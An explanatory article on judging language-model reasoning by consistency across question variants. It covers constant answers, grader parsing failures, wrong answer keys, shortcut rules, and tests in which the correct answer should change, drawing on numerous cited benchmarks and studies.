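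A model may also give **a constant answer** however the question changes. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on graphs of waves with different periods. The model usually answered 2π, whether the true period was π, 2π or 4π. This answer is right when the period is 2π, so a constant answer doesn't always fail on every variant. On paraphrases, which share one correct answer, it is either always right or always wrong.

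Constant answers are an even bigger problem when there is no answer key. In a preliminary experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, Oesterheld explored whether consistency could measure competence in philosophy, where people often disagree about the right answer. Models rated written critiques from 0 to 1, including 398 that differed from another critique only in wording. A model that gives every critique nearly the same rating will also rate both wordings alike, so it gets an almost perfect consistency score without evaluating the critiques.

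Oesterheld's remedy is to compare the effect of rewording with how much the model's ratings vary in general:

inconsistency = average of (x − y)² / variance of the model's ratings over all critiques,

where x and y are the model's expected ratings of the two wordings. Because each expected rating comes from a limited number of samples, Oesterheld subtracts the sampling noise from the squared difference.

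Suppose one model rates everything close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and rates two wordings 0.50 and 0.51. The squared difference is 0.0001, and dividing it by the variance, also 0.0001, gives an inconsistency of 1. Another model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, and it rates the two wordings 0.30 and 0.35. The squared difference is 0.0025, 25 times as large, but dividing it by the variance of 0.0625 gives an inconsistency of 0.04.

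The corrected score was still only weakly related to competence. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error in judging the critiques was 0.38, and it fell to 0.19 when Oesterheld included an outlier. GPT 4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. Oesterheld also points out that the correction is flawed because a model can lower its inconsistency by giving many ratings of exactly 0 or 1, which increases the variance.

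### Answers that the grader cannot read

A grading program can make good answers look like consistent failure. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One prompt asked the models to think step by step and put the answer's letter on the last line, but the grader looked for the letter at the start of the reply, where it found words such as "Let" or "First".

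Average accuracy with this prompt was 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for the other four prompts. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 9.8%. The variance of its individual results, m(1 − m), where m is accuracy, would fall from 0.19 to 0.09, so the model would look much steadier despite being much less accurate.

Karmakar and Chatterjee then graded the same replies in two other ways. Searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered an average of 93.8% of the lost accuracy. Adding "Final answer:" to each reply and making the model choose one letter recovered 102.7%. All five models had scored below the 25% that guessing would give, which is a useful warning sign because a model that doesn't know the answers should score near that rate.

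### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | What the wrong answers usually look like | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | correct when a person works them out | solve some variants by hand |
| One wrong procedure | follow a pattern, such as missing rounding | read the solutions or programs |
| Task beyond the model | vary without a clear pattern, or reflect a weak preference | try easier variants of the same rule |
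| Constant answer | the same for all variants | use variants with different correct answers |
| Unreadable answer | blank or stray characters in the grading record | read the full replies or change the answer format |

These checks can change the result considerably. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), AI agents behaved consistently in 61 combinations of model and hard question, and the grader marked 52 wrong. The paper describes only about 70% of these as true cases of a model committing to a wrong answer. The high failure rate is also less surprising because the "hard" questions were those with an average score below 40%.

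The first step is to count the families that a model always fails, since that number can't be worked out from mean accuracy or average variance. With only five variants per family, a model will fail every variant of some families by bad luck, so it is worth generating more variants of those families before looking for a cause.

The next step is to compare the wrong answers, which the evaluator can do directly when the variants are paraphrases. If the variants change the numbers, the evaluator has to work out the answer a suspected mistake would produce for each one, such as the unrounded number of vans, and check whether the model's answers match.

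*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) made such a comparison for repeated runs of a task in which models follow paths in an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Random errors would be unlikely to match that often, because there are so many possible sequences. Matching answers could also mean that the answer key is wrong, since a model that is always correct would then give the same answer each time and be marked wrong.

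Mehta found that GPT-5's five failed code changes for a task had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.53 for changes for different tasks. Mehta concludes that the model produced the same wrong fix each time. This is weak evidence, because two attempts at the same bug will often edit the same code even if they contain different mistakes.

Reading the solutions gives better evidence. In one of Mehta's tasks, a program silently converted one type of data, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in the future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. Zou and colleagues found a similar repeated error when they asked GPT-4o whether a V-shaped graph was smooth at x = 0. On seven of eight variants with the corner elsewhere, the model still placed it at x = 0. Its explanations showed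 that it was misreading the graph, which would not have been clear from its final answers alone.

To **verify the answer keys**, evaluators can start with the families that several models fail. Tan and colleagues found that models seldom share consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. If unrelated models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key may be wrong.

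In Zhou and colleagues' results, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B with worked solutions each solved 99.9% of the MATH originals, but only 71.5% and 71.8% of the variants. Comparing the two models' answers to the variants they failed could help explain the drop. Wrong answer keys would be a likely cause if the answers matched, while memorisation of the originals would be a better explanation if they differed.

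Finally, evaluators can **rerun the test with another answer format**. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B failed every variant in 133 GSM8K families when it wrote ordinary worked solutions, but in only 37 families when it wrote programs. So in at least 96 of the 133 families, the model could solve at least one variant when the computer did the arithmetic.

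## Does stable accuracy show that a model reasons?

Stable accuracy shows that a model can handle the kind of variation the evaluator tested, but not how it does so. A model can get every variant right by applying the rule, by using a shortcut that works for all of them, or because its training included similar variants. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator also needs questions in which the rule changes and the answer should change with it.

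This matters more now that some models are almost stable on the older tests. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, each paired with its original. When the model reasoned in writing, its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the modified problems, and it solved the original but failed the modified version in 1.8% of pairs.

### From stable scores to an applied rule

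Suppose a model solves 300 randomly drawn fog variants out of 300. An evaluator might then reason as follows:

1. The model's family accuracy is very likely at least 99%.
2. It will therefore solve nearly all other variants from this template.
3. It must be applying the rule, which is to divide the width of the city by d and multiply by t.
4. It can therefore apply the rule to larger numbers and longer problems, and can probably learn new rules too.

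Steps 1 and 2 are sound, but step 3 is not, because other procedures give the same answers on this template. The numbers always appear in the order d, t, y, so a model could divide the third number by the first and multiply by the second. This gives the correct answer to all 90,720 questions, even though it doesn't depend on what the numbers mean. If the question gave the city's 28-mile width first, then the 4 miles and 33 minutes, the same procedure would give about 4.7 minutes instead of the correct 231.

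An evaluator can rule out this shortcut by changing the order of the numbers. But shortcuts that depend on something else in the template would still work.

Step 4 can fail even if the model really applies the rule. Larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely, and Yang and colleagues found that models often got the arithmetic wrong when a problem's numbers changed. Adding clauses to problems also lowered accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. Stable results on short problems with small numbers are therefore weak evidence that results will be stable on longer problems or with larger numbers.

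### Practice on similar variants

Training on variants of a rule can make a model much more consistent on that rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC, a small model with 18 million parameters, on their 1,600 grid puzzles. It solved all ten test grids for only 2% of the puzzles with three examples of each, but for 58.3% with 24 examples, more than twice the share for the best large reasoning model they tested.

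VARC had been trained on each of these rules, while the large models had to infer each one from three examples in the prompt. VARC may well have learned many of the rules properly, but its high score doesn't show that it could work out a new one. The same doubt applies to any large model whose training data may have included problems generated from similar templates.

In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) examined how far such learning extends. They argue that accuracy on these puzzles reflects a mix of finding a rule, carrying it out and remembering similar puzzles. VARC lets researchers study the first two separately because it stores a list of 512 numbers meant to represent each puzzle's rule, which a shared network then uses to transform the grid.

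In one experiment, each rule moved a single coloured cell by up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically, which gives 121 possible rules. Deliège and colleagues trained the model on some of these moves. For each remaining move, they kept the network fixed and searched for a list of numbers that would make it produce that move.

With 33 well-spaced moves in training, the search succeeded for almost all the other moves, but these lay between moves the model had already learned. In another version, the model had learned to move a cell one place and three places to the right, but the researchers found no list that would move it four places. An evaluator who tested only the moves in between would see high, stable accuracy and might wrongly conclude that the model could move a cell any distance.

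### Does instability show a lack of reasoning?

Mirzadeh and colleagues take mixed results across variants as a sign that a model is not reasoning formally. Even if this is correct, perfectly stable results wouldn't show that a model is reasoning formally, because it might still be using a shortcut.

Ivanova and colleagues object that a model can choose the right operations every time and still make arithmetic mistakes. The share of failures that are arithmetic mistakes depends on the model and the problem. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) tested five models, all now old, on a problem about a virus whose total cases double each day. In one modified version, they triple. Wrong solution steps accounted for 93.2% of the models' errors on this version, whereas 82.1% of human errors were in the calculation. The human participants mostly blamed fatigue from doing so many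 problems.

Arithmetic also doesn't seem to explain Claude Haiku 4.5's small remaining losses. When Kutakh had the model write Python code to do the calculations, its results became slightly less stable, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhou and colleagues start from the principle that true reasoning requires invariance, so problems with the same structure should get the same solution however they look. This is compatible with the objection about arithmetic if "solution" means the procedure and not the final number. But invariance is only a necessary condition for reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their trained models may have produced more uniform results because they committed to a wrong pattern.

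### How stable is human reasoning?

People's answers vary too, and we don't usually conclude from this that they can't reason. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 100 people who solved the same 64 syllogisms twice, a week apart. A syllogism gives two premises and asks what follows from them. For example, nothing follows about architects and chemists from the premises "all architects are bakers" and "all chemists are bakers".

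The researchers measured the distance between two complete sets of answers, counting "all" and "some", for example, as different features of an answer. Sets from different people were about 11.5 units apart on average, and two sets from the same person were about 9.0 units apart. People therefore had recognisable patterns of reasoning, but their answers still changed considerably within a week.

Bombach and colleagues also measured how much each answer differed from the same person's answers to the most similar syllogisms. They sorted the participants into three groups. The most accurate group (67% correct) varied least, but the least accurate group (30%) varied less than the middle group (38%). Someone who answered "no valid conclusion" to all 64 syllogisms would show no variation and get 37 right.

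People were less likely to correct wrong answers that fitted their usual pattern. Among wrong first answers to syllogisms with no valid conclusion, those that stood out from their neighbours by one standard deviation more had 41% higher odds of being corrected a week later. A consistent mistake may be a sign of a settled but faulty method, at least in people.

### Tests in which the answer should change

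A model that ignores the rule can pass any test in which the rule stays the same. To detect this, an evaluator can add a *partner question*, which looks similar but requires a different procedure. For example, the evaluator could change the Harborview question so that the mist has already covered the first 4 miles of the 28-mile city. The remaining 24 miles take 6 × 33 = 198 minutes, but a model that repeats the usual procedure would still answer 231. The evaluator gives credit only if the model solves both questions.

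CheckList, the toolkit for testing language software, already combined these two ideas. Besides invariance tests, it has *directional expectation tests*, in which a change to the input should move the output in a known direction.

Invariance tests alone cannot rule out memorisation, even with careful scoring. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) changes how the quantities in a problem are written but not their values. It reports separately whether a model's answers are correct, unchanged or consistently wrong. This catches stable mistakes, but a model that had memorised the right answer would still pass, because that answer is the same in every version.

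People often fail partner questions too. The premises "all architects are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" imply that all architects are chemists. If the second premise becomes "all chemists are bakers", that conclusion no longer follows. Bombach and colleagues cite an analysis of six earlier studies in which 47% of participants still drew that conclusion, and only 31% correctly answered that nothing follows.

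### Deleting and rewriting logical rules

*Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation* (Bao and Fu, 2026) shows how much an evaluator can miss by testing only invariance. Each problem gives a fact about someone, such as "Anne is green or blue", and a chain of rules: green people are cold, cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. The model then answers four true-or-false questions about what follows.

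The researchers trained three small models on 80 such problems and then changed the problems in several ways:

- **Deleting a redundant rule** leaves the answers the same, because the other rules still support them.
- **Rewriting rules** also keeps the answers. For example, "if someone is green, they are cold" becomes "if someone is not cold, they are not green". Bao and Fu tested six kinds of rewriting separately and then combined two to five of them.
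- **Deleting an essential rule** breaks the chain, so some conclusions no longer follow.
- **Adding a contradictory fact** tests whether the model withdraws its conclusions.

| Change | Should the answers change? | BERT | Qwen2-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant rule deleted | no | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One kind of rewriting (lowest of six scores) | no | 99.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
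| Several kinds combined | no | 100% | 64.5% | 99.3% |
| Essential rule deleted | yes | 29.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Contradictory fact added | yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

BERT scored at least 99% on every test in which the answers should stay the same, but it got fewer than a third of the answers right when an essential rule was deleted. An evaluator who ran only the first kind of test would report excellent accuracy with almost no spread.

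Guessing on true-or-false questions would give 50%, so the scores of 25% to 29.5% after this deletion are below chance, although Bao and Fu describe them as near chance. The scores suggest that the models mostly kept giving their original answers. If the deletion changes the correct answer to three of the four questions, a model that keeps its original answers scores 25%. Bao and Fu offer a similar explanation, that the models often behave as if the missing rule were still there.

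The models may not have been using the rules. If the original answers were all "true", a model that had learned to answer "true" every time would get 100% on the original problems and fail as these models did when the answers changed. This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen2, because its accuracy fell on problems that combined several kinds of rewriting.

The contradiction test is harder to interpret. In classical logic, every conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so the original conclusions would still follow. The benchmark's scoring instead assumes that a cautious reasoner would withdraw them. The models never did so, scoring 0%, but this score does not show that they broke a rule of classical logic.

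These results are weak evidence about today's leading models. The three models were small, and they had trained on the original versions of 320 of the 400 questions in each altered test. It would be worth repeating the comparison with stronger models and no special training.

### Following absurd rules

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 larger models on both surface changes and rule changes. Each model read a description of a football shootout, with five shots per team, and had to say who won. In one version, teams earned ice cream instead of points for hitting the net, which doesn't change how the winner is decided. In others, teams scored by missing, or the lowest score won. Each model judged 100 games per version.

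A model that always applied the ordinary rule would do badly on these last two versions, where the team that would normally lose wins. It would be right only when the teams are level, which happens in 252 of 1,024 cases, or about 25%, if hits and misses are equally likely.

| Model | Ordinary rules | Ice cream | Misses score | Lowest score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
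| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94% | 95% | 89% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81% | 87% | 48% | 78% |

GPT-4.1-mini would have looked perfect without the last column. Gemma-2-27B did slightly better with ice cream than with points, but much worse when misses scored. Its 48% on that version is still well above 25%, so it must have followed the new rule at least some of the time.

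It isn't clear that familiarity with ordinary football caused the models' errors. In a separate analysis of six OpenAI and Google models, Albright and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with greater uncertainty. They concluded that the errors could be due to chance and did not establish a bias towards real-world rules. A more direct check would measure how often a wrong answer names the team that would have won under the ordinary rules.

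The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Nemotron Ultra, judged every game correctly in all seven versions. This is better evidence that they follow stated rules than 700 correct results under ordinary scoring would be, because a habit of counting hits can't explain it. But the task requires counting only ten shots, so the result doesn't show that they could follow harder rules.

Even this stability depended on the prompt. When Albright and colleagues added three solved examples, DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell to 88% accuracy on the version where misses score. Average accuracy across all models also fell, partly because the examples and test questions came from the half of the games that models had found hardest. But the two reasoning models had solved all the games without examples, so harder games can't easily explain why their accuracy fell.

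### Right answers from unintended rules

Asking a model to state its rule gives some evidence of how it reached an answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and required both the output grid and a description of the rule. They then judged whether each description gave the intended rule, an unintended rule that fit the examples, or a wrong rule.

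When the models received the grids as text, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids.

In one puzzle, the correct output was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to sort the least frequent colours by code number and choose the second smallest. This gives the correct answer, 5, for a row coded 2, 5, 8, but it also gives 5 for a row coded 5, 2, 8, where the middle colour is 2. Variants that kept the codes in ascending order would not expose the mistake.

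The models' descriptions agreed with their output grids in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. A description is therefore a reasonable guide to how a model solved a puzzle, though it may not match the method the model used.

When the models saw the grids as images, accuracy instead understated how often they had found the intended rule. With access to Python, o3 described the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, because it often failed to apply the rule it had found.

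A model's accuracy can also stay stable while the rules it gives change. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles. Overall accuracy and the shares of intended, unintended and wrong rules stayed about the same, but the rule fell into the same category in all three runs on only 54% to 56% of puzzles. Some of these changes may reflect inconsistent labelling, since two people classifying the same rule agreed only about 85% of the time.

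### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, found an even larger gap between answers and explanations. Four models answered yes-or-no questions about AI-written performance reviews and career statements, giving a reason each time. Each model judged every text 90 times at temperature zero, so the study measures run-to-run noise, not differences between variants.

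The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But when the models judged whether a review had at most 200 words, the most common reason accounted for only about 19% of runs. The models reached the same verdict from different word counts, such as 185 and 192. These counts can't all be right, so at least some of the stable verdicts rested on false reasons. When the models had to find specific project examples in the text, the reasons were about 96% stable.

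Some of the other low scores are less worrying. Shergadwala's method counts two reasons as different if they cite different evidence. A judge that calls a statement "action-oriented" because of the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another therefore looks unstable, even though both words could be good evidence.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study how a model represents rules internally. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B after it read the examples for each puzzle. They then tested whether this activity was more similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. In one of the model's middle layers, the activity for a puzzle was closer to that for a puzzle with the same operation than to that for one with a different operation 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still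 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked similar.

This suggests that the model represents something about the operation and not just the appearance of the grids. Yet it solved all ten test grids for less than a quarter of the puzzles, so representing the operation was not enough to apply the rule reliably. It's also unknown whether the model uses these representations to produce its answers. Mondorf and colleagues propose testing this by shifting the model's internal activity towards a different operation and checking whether its output changes accordingly.
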